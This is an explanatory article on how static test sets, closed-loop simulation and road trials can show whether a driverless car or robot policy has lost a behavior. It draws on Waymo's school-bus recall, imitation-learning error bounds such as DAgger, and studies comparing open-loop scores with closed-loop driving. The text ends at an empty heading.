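# Static Test Sets, Closed-Loop Rollouts and Road Trials as Evidence That a Robot or Car Has Lost a Behavior

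## What does it mean to say that a robot no longer does something?

When a driverless car or a robot does something dangerous or illegal, its maker usually changes the software and then has to show that the change worked. The evidence can come from recorded sensor data, simulation, or trials on real streets and in real workplaces. A fix can look complete in one of these and fail in another. Before anyone can weigh the evidence, somebody has to say exactly what the machine is supposed to have stopped doing.

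A driverless car comes up to a school bus that has stopped to let children on. The bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the driver's side) is out. The car stops, but some seconds later it drives past the bus with the arm still out. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software over this behavior in December 2025.

Engineers call the program that drives the car its *policy*. It is usually a neural network or a set of modules that includes neural networks. At each instant the policy receives an *observation*, which is whatever the sensors pick up, such as camera images, laser range readings and the car's own speed. It outputs an *action*, such as a steering angle and a speed, or a short path for a controller to follow. The *state* is the full situation, including parts the sensors miss, such as a child hidden behind a bus. Each action changes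 the state, and the new state produces the next observation. A *rollout* is one run of this loop from a starting scene to an end, with the policy in control throughout. Its *trajectory* is the sequence of states along the way.

The *target behavior* is the specific thing the maker wants the fix to remove. Any appearance of it after the fix is a *recurrence*, and the policy before the fix is the *unfixed version*.

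### A yes-or-no test on a whole trajectory

"Drives on past a school bus" is too vague to test. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual way to make such a description precise. It defines a trajectory as a list of states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and a safety property, ψ, as a condition that the whole list either satisfies or violates.

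For the school bus, most of the wording already exists in law. Under Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, a driver approaching a bus with its signal on must stop before reaching it and "may not proceed until" the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the car to go, or the signal stops. The word "until" has an exact counterpart in temporal logic, the notation that testers commonly use for conditions that unfold over time. The formula ψ₁ U ψ₂ means that ψ₁ holds at least until ψ₂ becomes true. From the moment the car stops, then, the rule is:

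(the car stays where it is) U (the bus moves off, or its driver signals the car to go, or the signal stops)

The target behavior occurs in a trajectory if the car breaks this rule at any point.

The tester still has to decide what counts as a pass and what counts as a stop. If a rollout ends while the bus is still loading and the car is still waiting, the sensible verdict is a pass, because the law sets no time by which the bus must release the traffic. The definition of a stop matters more. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, describes the fault as covering cars that were "stopped or stopping". In the earliest event that Waymo traced to the fault, the car slowed to 5 mph and then carried on, so a test that checked only cars that had come to a full stop would have missed it.

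The tester also needs to know which meetings with a bus count. Texas drivers need not stop for a bus on a separate roadway, though a left-turn lane does not make two roadways separate. A car that passes a bus across a physical barrier has done nothing wrong, so the pass is not evidence that the car has lost the target behavior. An *encounter* is one occasion on which the target behavior could have occurred, so such passes do not count as encounters.

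Nobody can apply this test to a single frame. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that met a bus loading students on East Oltorf Street in Austin on January 12, 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and the Waymo drove past afterward with the bus's stop arms still out. A still image taken while the three cars were passing would show a driverless car obeying the law and human drivers breaking it.

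A frame that seems to show a violation is no more reliable. Suppose it shows the car level with the bus and the arm out. The bus driver may have waved the car on a moment earlier, or the car may have braked too late and be standing still, which is a different offense. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., 2020) notes that speed and acceleration are not directly visible in a single camera image, so the frame does not show whether the car is moving. The verdict depends on whether the signal came first, then the stop, then the departure, with no release in between.

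### Outcome and cause

The test above defines the behavior by its outcome (the car left too early), regardless of cause. Engineers who have to repair the software tend to define a behavior by its cause. The recall filing contains both definitions.

Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software determined that a car yielding to a school bus might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, it could move the car on. This feature already existed, but the behavior appeared only with the software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking someone. No single part was broken, because the old feature was acting much as its designers intended on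 a new, mistaken prediction.

A fix can satisfy one definition and not the other. The Austin car had sent a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car resumed its trip. Judged by outcome, the behavior recurred two months after Waymo had finished installing the fix, but judged by cause it may not have recurred, since the wrong answer came from a person and the known facts do not involve a mistaken belief about blocking the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the second conclusion could change.

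The outcome can also disappear while the error that caused it remains. For example, a rule could hold the brakes on whenever a school bus's stop arm is out, while the prediction software still wrongly classifies the car as being in the way. The car would no longer pass stopped school buses, but the error could still make it move at the wrong time where the rule does not apply, such as next to a public bus.

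Counts of incidents depend on whether the behavior is defined by its outcome or by the fault behind it. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) describes the recall by outcome, as a response to robotaxis illegally passing stopped buses in several states. The 12 citations in Waymo's filing are only those that the company linked to the particular fault. Comparing one kind of count from before a fix with the other kind from after it shows very little.

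The outcome definition is the better standard for a maker's claim that a behavior is gone. A child crossing in front of the bus is in the same danger whichever part of the system failed, and an outside observer can check an outcome from video without access to the software. Its weakness is that failures the fix never addressed still count against the fix. Investigators therefore need to know the cause as well. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the regulator's recall query of November 2026 covers both the adequacy of the remedy and the causes of the incidents that followed it.

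How easily engineers can find the cause of a behavior depends on how the policy is built. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 robot race organized by the US defense research agency DARPA, ran on about thirty software modules. In such a modular design, engineers can trace a bad decision to, for example, a missed detection. In an end-to-end system, where one neural network turns sensor data into driving commands, Tampuu and colleagues consider it difficult or even impossible to work out why the model misbehaved. The difference has since narrowed, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current end-to-end systems keep readable intermediate stages, such as maps of occupied space, though failures remain hard to localize when engineers train all the stages together. An outcome definition is therefore the only one available for some policies.

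### Where the evidence comes from

In an *open-loop test*, testers score the policy's outputs, but those outputs do not change what the policy sees next. The inputs usually come from a *static test set*, a fixed collection of recorded inputs that testers chose without running the policy. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy acts in a simulator or on a real street, and its actions determine what it sees next.

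| | Open-loop test | Closed-loop simulation | Real-world trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the policy receives** | Recorded sensor data, the same whatever the policy outputs | Simulated data that respond to each action | Live sensor data from the street |
| **What testers can observe** | Each output, next to what the recorded driver did | The whole trajectory, in a simulated world | The whole trajectory, with real buses, drivers and remote staff |
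| **Cost** | Low | Moderate: computing time and the work of building scenes | High: vehicles, staff, and time spent waiting for buses |
| **Risk to people** | None | None | Real |
| **Repeatability** | Exact | High, apart from random elements in the simulator | Low |

In an open-loop test of the bus scene, the recording might show a human driver waiting 40 seconds for the bus. If the policy outputs "go" at second 12, the tester marks an error, but the recording continues unchanged, and at second 13 the policy receives an image from a car still standing in front of the bus. It never receives the view from alongside the bus, where it might have braked again or sped up. The yes-or-no test applies to a trajectory, which this policy has not produced. For the same reason, open-loop tests can also miss compounding error, in which small deviations lead a policy into unfamiliar situations where it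 errs more. Open-loop tests are still used because they are cheap, repeat exactly and use real sensor data.

In simulation, the car rolls forward after the "go" at second 12, so the tester can see whether it passes the bus and answer the yes-or-no question. In their surveys, Tampuu and colleagues call closed-loop testing in simulation easy and not costly, while Guan and colleagues list heavy computation among its drawbacks. Both can be right, because the first survey compares simulation with road testing and the second compares it with scoring recorded data. Simulation does not establish whether a real car on a real street would do the same.

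Some tests fall between static test sets and closed-loop rollouts. Guan and colleagues describe NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving logs that scores a planned path for safety and progress. The other road users move exactly as they did in the log, so a bus driver will not react if the car creeps forward.

Road trials can include things the simulator's builders left out, such as a remote assistant in Michigan who gives the car a wrong answer. But each encounter happens only once, so a tester cannot send both the unfixed and the fixed version through it. Testing experimental software in live traffic also endangers people who never agreed to take part.

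### How much a maker can claim

"The car no longer does it" can stand for claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the behavior did not recur on a particular set of recorded inputs. An open-loop test can fully establish this, because the inputs are finite and anyone with the data can rerun them. The result covers only those inputs. If the unfixed version also passes on them, the result is not evidence that the fix worked.

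A stronger claim is that recurrence stays below a stated rate under stated conditions, for example less than once in 10,000 encounters, in daylight, on undivided streets in Austin. Corso and colleagues put the underlying quantity in mathematical form. Let x be one possible course of events outside the tester's control: when the bus stops, how long it loads, what the other cars do. Let p(x) be the probability of that course of events, and let v(x) equal 1 if the resulting trajectory violates the safety property and 0 if it does not. For a finite list of possibilities, the failure probability is

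P(fail) = Σ p(x) · v(x)

In the sum over every x, the policy affects only v. The conditions are in p, and a change in p alone can change the answer. Suppose a fixed policy still drives on in 1 of every 100 encounters in which the arm stays out for more than a minute, and never in shorter ones. If a tenth of encounters last that long, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. If half do, the same software has a rate of 1 in 200. A rate is therefore close to meaningless without its conditions. Rollouts and road trials can each support a claim about the rate under their own conditions.

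The strongest claim is that the behavior will not recur under any conditions. No number of clean runs can establish this, though one counterexample refutes it. Corso and colleagues explain that in black-box testing, where the tester can feed a system inputs and watch the results but cannot reason about its inner workings, proving that no failure exists could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. Short of that, more clean samples only add confidence. A proof needs formal verification, which uses a mathematical model of the system and covers every execution the model allows. In 2020, Corso and colleagues judged this feasible for small neural networks but generally out of reach for those with millions of parameters. Guan and colleagues still find formal verification of end-to-end driving policies much less developed than benchmark testing.

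A finished proof would also hold only under its model's assumptions. Suppose engineers had proved that a Waymo car never leaves a stopped bus too early, assuming that human assistants answer questions about buses correctly. Even if the proof were flawless, the car on East Oltorf Street would still have driven on, because that assumption was false there.

### Suppressed or removed

A policy can stop showing a behavior in two ways. The behavior is *suppressed* if the mechanism that produced it is still there but something overrides it. It is *removed* if the policy no longer has the capacity to produce it.

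Waymo's remedy, as the filing describes it, looks like suppression. The updated software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out, but nothing in the filing suggests that Waymo removed the feature that makes its cars give way. There are good reasons to keep that feature, since a car that never made room for a bus would cause other problems. The filing also mentions other enhancements around school buses without describing them, so the full remedy may go further.

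A safety filter suppresses a behavior from outside the policy. The policy proposes a path, and the filter rejects it if it breaks a rule. Guan and colleagues warn that such filters can mask weaknesses in the underlying planner, and they ask researchers to report how often the filter steps in. That frequency would help show whether the policy still has the school bus fault. If the filter blocks a departure at every tenth bus, the policy is as faulty as before even though the car's record is clean.

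A policy that consists of one trained network has no labeled feature to delete or override. In such cases, *unlearning* attempts removal by changing the trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen behavior, without retraining it from scratch. Rollouts in which the behavior never appears cannot show whether removal succeeded, because a network that has lost the capacity for the behavior and one that only suppresses it can produce identical trajectories in every scene a tester tries.

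The difference matters when something else changes. Before the release of August 20, 2025, Waymo's cars had the feature that later sent them past school buses, but the company knows of no case in which it did so during that time. A test before the release would probably not have found the behavior. Then an update to a different part of the software triggered it. A suppressed behavior can return in the same way, so a test that finds no sign of it in one release does not show that it will be absent from the next.

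## Why can a fix pass on recorded data and fail in motion?

Suppose engineers retrain a policy on recordings of human drivers who waited properly at school buses. On the street, the new policy brakes a little late, and the car stops half a meter farther forward than the human drivers did. The next camera image shows the bus from an angle slightly different from most of the training images, so the policy's next output is less reliable, and the car creeps forward. After several such steps, the stop arm is at the very edge of the image, where it almost never appeared in the recordings. Each error was small, but together they pushed the car into a situation with almost no examples in the training data.

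The *state distribution* of a policy π, written d(π), is how often each possible situation arises while the policy is in control. A static test set built from recordings of the *expert*, the person or program whose driving the policy learned to imitate, measures the policy's errors on the expert's distribution, d(π\*), but on the road the policy encounters d(π). Most machine learning can ignore this difference because a program that labels photographs, for example, doesn't affect which photograph comes next. Bagnell (2015) writes in *An Invitation to Imitation* that learning errors cascade in imitation but are independent in ordinary supervised learning.

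### How fast errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. They studied policies that learn from demonstrations. The simplest method, *behavior cloning*, trains a policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result compactly. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's in a state drawn from d(π\*). Let every step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. Then

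J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The square comes from a short argument. Until its first mistake, the policy is in states that the expert would also have reached, so the chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most ε. After it, the policy may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case every remaining step costs the full 1. A first mistake at step 1 can therefore cost T, one at step 2 can cost T − 1, and so on. The sum is

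ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

which is never more than T²ε. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the expected number would be only Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 0.1 mistakes, against a ceiling of 10.

The compounding that the ceiling allows for can actually happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and receives its own previous output as an input. With the same 100 steps and error rate, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, 47 times what the test score would suggest. Still, many policies do far better than the ceiling because they drift back to familiar states after a mistake. Bagnell advises reading T as the time over which one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the whole drive.

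### Training on the policy's own runs

Ross and colleagues used a human expert's demonstrations to train a simple controller to steer a kart in a video game, on a track the kart could fall off. Bagnell reports that the controller's errors on held-out recordings were close to its training errors, so it had not merely memorized its data. It still failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of additional expert driving fixed this. The expert's laps were nearly all alike, and hardly any showed how to get back from the edge.

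The remedy is to collect data where the learner actually goes. For short tasks, engineers can train a separate policy for each step. The first policy makes the first move, the expert takes over, and the second policy learns from what the expert does in the resulting state. Each policy then meets the same distribution in use as in training, and the expected errors fall back to Tε. A separate policy for every fraction of a second of driving would be absurd, so Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which keeps a single policy and works in rounds:

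1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded runs.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states. In the simplest version the policy's own actions still control the vehicle.
4. Add these answers to the data, train a new policy on everything so far, and return to step 2.

With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

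J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the lowest average error that any single available policy could reach on the states collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow in proportion to T². At a school bus, a car that has rolled half a meter too far can still stop, but a car already past the bus cannot undo the violation, and DAgger helps most with the states between these two.

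After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle because the expert had never been in that position and so had never shown how to leave it. Adding 5,000 expert examples per round did not help, but with DAgger the policy learned to escape because the stuck positions were added to its training data.

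### A fix with a perfect test score

The same mechanism can bring back a behavior that a fix seems to have removed. In an invented example, the fixed policy never shows the behavior in the kinds of states that the recordings contain, but at each step it has a 1% chance of leaving those states, perhaps by stopping in an odd place. Once outside, it does not return, and at each later step it has a 5% chance of showing the behavior again.

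A static test set drawn from the recorded states shows zero failures, whether it has a thousand frames or a billion. To find the chance of recurrence in a rollout of 100 steps, add up the ways in which the policy can avoid it. It may never leave the recorded states, which has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰. Or it may leave at some step k and then get through the remaining 100 − k steps without a relapse:

P(no recurrence) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ + Σ 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ · 0.01 · 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, with k running from 1 to 100

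The first term is 0.366. The sum is a geometric series equal to 0.01 · (0.99¹⁰⁰ − 0.95¹⁰⁰) / (0.99 − 0.95), or 0.090. The two add up to 0.456, so the chance of recurrence is 1 − 0.456, or about 54%.

The result depends heavily on whether the policy can recover. Suppose that at each step outside, the policy has a 5% chance of relapse, a 20% chance of returning to recorded states and a 75% chance of staying where it is. The chance of at least one recurrence is then much lower:

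| Steps in the rollout | Recurrence, no way back | Recurrence, 20% chance of return per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 26% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 54% | 17% |
| 200 | 83% | 32% |

If a policy cannot recover from errors, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the risk by about three and a half, close to the factor of four that quadratic growth would give. Doubling a long rollout only roughly doubles the risk for a policy that can recover. Both policies get the same perfect score on the recordings.

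The policy can make errors and still get a perfect score because the test counts only relapses. Stopping half a meter too far forward is not a relapse, so it passes. The ε in the theorems includes every disagreement with the expert, and by that measure this policy could have an error rate of 1% or more. A tester who also scored small deviations would get some warning that the policy tends to leave the recorded states, but still couldn't measure the 5%, because it describes states that the test set does not contain.

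### Situations that the fix itself creates

Any new policy has a new state distribution, but a fix deliberately changes the distribution exactly where the target behavior used to occur. If the unfixed car drove off after 12 seconds, its logs don't show what happens when it keeps waiting. The fixed car has to wait for perhaps another half minute, during which a driver behind it may honk, the bus driver may make an ambiguous gesture, or other cars may pull around it, as three did in Austin. The unfixed car rarely stayed long enough to record any of this.

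Recordings of human drivers include long waits, but those waits begin where people normally stop. The recordings rarely show a driver who has rolled forward by mistake and now has to stay put, just as the expert in the Mario game never stood against an obstacle. They also contain no wrong answers from remote assistants, such as the one the Austin car received.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, note that open-loop evaluation does not check whether a policy can recover after drifting from the expert's path. Guan and colleagues describe how ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving policy, added recoveries to its training data by artificially disturbing trajectories. But people have to choose the disturbances, and a fix can lead the car into situations they did not anticipate.

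In DAgger's terms, a maker that retrains a policy on incidents from the unfixed version has completed one round. The retrained policy then reaches different states, and the maker can record them only by running it. Those recordings suit this version of the policy, but the next patch may change the distribution of states again.

### When more information makes driving worse

Besides reaching unfamiliar states, a policy can fail because it relies on the wrong cue, one that works in recordings because somebody else was driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This works very well on the recordings, where the light and the braking nearly always go together. On the road, the policy waits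 for a light that only its own braking can turn on. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard masked has to attend to a pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues took standard control tasks and added the previous action to what the policy could see. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Policies with and without this cue reached almost zero error on held-out expert data, but those with it needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that could see its previous action had a lower validation error but also a lower game score.

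Wang and colleagues compared two driving policies in a realistic video game, one that received the car's past positions and one that did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it controlled the car, it drove little more than half as far as the other policy and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

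A policy that repeats its previous action could make a school bus fix look excellent on recorded data. Suppose a human driver waits for a school bus for 40 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. The policy is right in all 400 frames of the wait because the human's previous action was always to stay. In a rollout, the previous action is the policy's own. If a small disturbance makes the car creep forward once, the policy repeats that movement and keeps going past the bus. Adding more recordings of patient drivers to the test set would produce the same high score without exposing this failure.

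Engineers cannot, in general, work out from recordings alone which observations cause an expert's actions, as De Haan and colleagues note. Their method trains one network on many possible sets of causes, then finds the right set either by asking an expert about selected states or by letting candidate policies act and comparing the rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) shows that training on recordings alone can reduce the problem when engineers already know that the previous action is the misleading cue. A maker still needs closed-loop runs to find out whether that training worked. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues present a method that needs no expert to answer questions in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023). They change the state in which a run begins and use what follows to decide which observations to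 mask.

### Does the error have to grow with time?

The T²ε bound describes a worst case, and theorists have since argued over whether it is too gloomy or too mild. The main result on the hopeful side comes from Foster, Block and Misra in 2024. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it as follows. Train a policy with the *log loss*, which penalizes it according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual action. Let Π be the set of policies that the training could produce, with |Π| members, and let n be the number of complete demonstrations. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

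D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here the distributions of whole trajectories under the policy and under the expert. If success on the task is a number between 0 and 1, the policy's expected success falls short of the expert's by at most D. The bound does not depend on the length of the task. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, D is at most about 0.06.

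The 2010 and 2024 results are compatible because the 2010 result starts from a given error rate per step, while the 2024 result starts from a given number of demonstrations and directly limits the error over the whole run. The 2024 result holds only if Π contains the expert's own policy and does not become much richer as the task gets longer. The size of the remaining gap also matters for a safety claim, because a shortfall of 0.06 would allow 6 failures in 100 rollouts.

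Rohatgi and colleagues examined what happens when the first condition fails, as it does when the expert remembers something the policy cannot see, such as a bus driver's wave two seconds ago. The dependence on length then returns, because even if some policy in the set is close to the expert, training with the log loss can select one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to the number of steps. They found a method that avoids this growth in principle but is computationally impractical. They also proved that no objective that simply adds up losses step by step can avoid this growth.

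Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, raise a more basic objection to applying the 2010 and 2024 guarantees to cars and robots. Both guarantees need a policy that exactly matches the expert's action most of the time. This is feasible when the actions are chess moves or words, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, and a policy that is off by a millionth of a degree has not matched the expert. They give a simple case in which the average error shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, while the probability of an exact match stays at zero.

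Once small errors of this kind are unavoidable, they can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the achievable error on the expert's data, up to a fixed cap, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. This happens even though the expert acts smoothly and the effect of any single disturbance dies away quickly. The errors grow because the demonstrations fit two different versions of the physics, and imitating the expert closely in one version makes the other unstable.

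The theorem assumes that the learner does not know the system's dynamics and cannot experiment or ask further questions. It also assumes that the policy has no memory and responds smoothly to the current state, with any randomness the same in every state. If any one of these restrictions on the policy is lifted, the construction no longer works. Behavior cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system itself may be unstable, however, every method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs has exponential error growth in the worst case.

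Later work has concentrated on preventing errors from growing exponentially. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that either of two common practices can do this. In *action chunking*, the policy outputs a sequence of actions and carries out several before using a new observation, which works if the system is stable without feedback. For less stable systems, engineers can add random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert corrects small deviations. Unlike DAgger, neither practice requires querying an expert repeatedly. In one simulated walking task, adding noise worked about as well as the iterative methods.

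*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) finds that much of the benefit of chunking comes from basing actions on slightly old observations, which were made earlier in the run, when less error had accumulated. A delayed policy, which acts at every step but bases each action on an older observation, often does as well as chunking. On 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, policies without memory succeeded 69% of the time, chunked policies 89% and delayed policies 94%. On several tasks, the policy without memory predicted held-out human actions about as well as the others but succeeded much less often.

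Their explanation of one failure applies closely to waiting. People who demonstrated how to open a drawer tended to pause once the gripper reached the handle. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy whose only input is the current frame cannot determine how long it has waited. It learns to move with a fixed probability at each step. If the person waits for 39 steps and moves on the 40th, that probability is 1 in 40, and the policy has about a 40% chance of moving within the first 20 steps. On the recording, the policy rates "wait" as by far the most likely action in all 40 frames, and this is correct in 39 of them. A car behind a bus whose stop arm is hidden by a passing truck would run the same risk of moving too early if its policy had no memory of the arm.

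For driving, the assumptions on both sides hold only in part. Steering and speed are continuous, which favors the pessimists. But car makers know their vehicles' dynamics well, and many current policies output a path several seconds long instead of a single command. Car makers know much less about how other people will react to the car, and a fix can change those reactions too. The hopeful theorems also assume complete demonstrations and a policy class that can represent the expert, and finding no relapses on recorded frames doesn't show that either assumption holds.

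## How well do open-loop scores predict closed-loop behavior?

In theory, a policy with a very small error on recordings can still drive badly. To find out how often this happens in practice, researchers score a set of driving policies on recorded data, let each one drive in a simulator, and calculate the correlation between the two scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores fit a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well they agree on the ranking. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation of that kind. If the open-loop score is an error, a useful test gives a clearly negative correlation, because policies with larger errors should drive worse. Some studies report only the strength of the correlation, without the minus sign.

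### Forty-five steering networks

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks learned to imitate a program that had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. They differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. In the main comparison, each network attempted 25 trips in a town and weather that the training data did not include.

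The open-loop score was the mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. Among the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between this error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, so the error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). Three of the networks had almost the same error in the new town, 0.0065 or 0.0066, but completed 1, 9 and 14 of their 25 trips.

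Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar accuracy. Both often strayed from the expert's steering angle. One completed most of its trips, and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, the crashing network made a large error in one turn, but it was too brief to change the network's average error much.

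Better test data raised the correlation. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments at which the researchers had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras, angled 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a car's camera would record after the car had drifted off course. Pseudo-simulation takes this idea further. Changing the error measure also helped. Scoring the network's output only as left, right or straight ahead gave a correlation of 0.65 on the original recordings. To the researchers' surprise, giving more weight to errors at high speed did not help, and neither did adding up errors over time.

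The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert program supplied the throttle and brake. The study therefore covers leaving the road or missing a turn, but not driving away from a school bus too early.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on 36 harder routes with 82 variants of one driving network. Their closed-loop measure was CARLA's *driving score*, the share of the route the car completes, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. Two of the best error measures from 2018 had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score. A new measure reached 0.69 by giving more weight to scenes in which the network was unsure. The researchers identified these scenes by running each network several times with random parts switched off and checking how much its outputs varied. However, they had deliberately made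 some of the 82 variants worse by switching off 10% to 30% of the network while it drove. A maker usually has to choose between versions much closer in quality, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

### The same scene tested twice

A correlation across policies does not show whether open-loop and closed-loop tests agree about a particular scene. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues checked this for two publicly available steering networks in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their larger study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), added a third network and used more than 700 simulated scenes, which took about 350 hours to run.

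The main comparison used 90 scenes. The researchers described each scene by 32 attributes, such as the weather and the shape of the road, and chose the 90 so that every pair of attribute values occurred at least once. In the open-loop test, each network received images from a car that was following the road correctly, and it failed if its average steering error was 2.5 degrees or more. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and failed if it strayed about a meter or more from the center of its lane.

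The researchers chose the two limits to match. A car at 30 km/h travels 22.5 meters in 2.7 seconds, which is a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. A constant error of 2.5 degrees over that distance moves the car sideways by 22.5 × sin(2.5°), or about 0.98 meters.

Adding up the results for the three networks gives 270 pairs of tests:

| | Passed in closed loop | Failed in closed loop | Total |
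|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed in open loop** | 44 | 150 | 194 |
| **Failed in open loop** | 2 | 74 | 76 |

Of the 194 open-loop passes, 77% failed when the network controlled the car. In one scene, the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every image, but the small errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 meters from the center of the lane.

The studies' abstracts state that large open-loop errors always led to safety violations, but the counts contain two exceptions. Both were only just over the open-loop limit and on short roads, where the run ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail. The result is also a little less impressive than it sounds because the networks failed 224 of the 270 closed-loop runs. At that rate, about 63 of the 76 runs over the open-loop limit would have failed even if open-loop error did not predict failure.

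Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for kinds of scenes in which open-loop testing could replace closed-loop testing. They used a rule-learning program to find scene attributes associated with agreement between the two tests, then ran more scenes to check each rule. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The best one applied to a single network on straight roads with paved surroundings. For another network, the tests disagreed in about 95% of scenes with curved roads. The rules had little in common across networks, so a maker could not rely on a rule from another study.

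### Distance from the human driver's path

For a policy that outputs a planned path, the traditional open-loop score is the *displacement error*, the distance between the planned positions and those that the human driver actually reached. If pₜ is the planned position at time step t and hₜ is the human's, then over T steps

average displacement error = (1/T) · Σ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖

The final displacement error uses only the last step.

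Displacement error does not depend on what is around the car. Suppose a human driver waits beside a school bus and a policy plans to creep past it at 1 km/h. That plan has the same displacement error as a plan to drive 1 km/h slower than a human driver did on an empty highway.

About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, involve simple straight driving. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes how a small network called AD-MLP matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes although it received only information about the car's own motion. It had no camera images, so it could not have detected a bus. Whether such a network scores well depends on the recordings. In *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), AD-MLP completed none of the routes in a closed-loop benchmark, but it also had the worst displacement error of all the methods on that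 benchmark's recordings, so the open-loop score there was a clear warning of the closed-loop failure.

Dauner and others (2023) used nuPlan, a larger collection of recordings with its own simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that their study found no meaningful correlation between displacement errors and closed-loop performance. The method that ranked first in the open-loop part of that year's nuPlan competition did poorly in closed loop. Open-loop scores favored planners that had learned from human driving, while planners built from hand-written rules did well in closed loop.

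### The NAVSIM score

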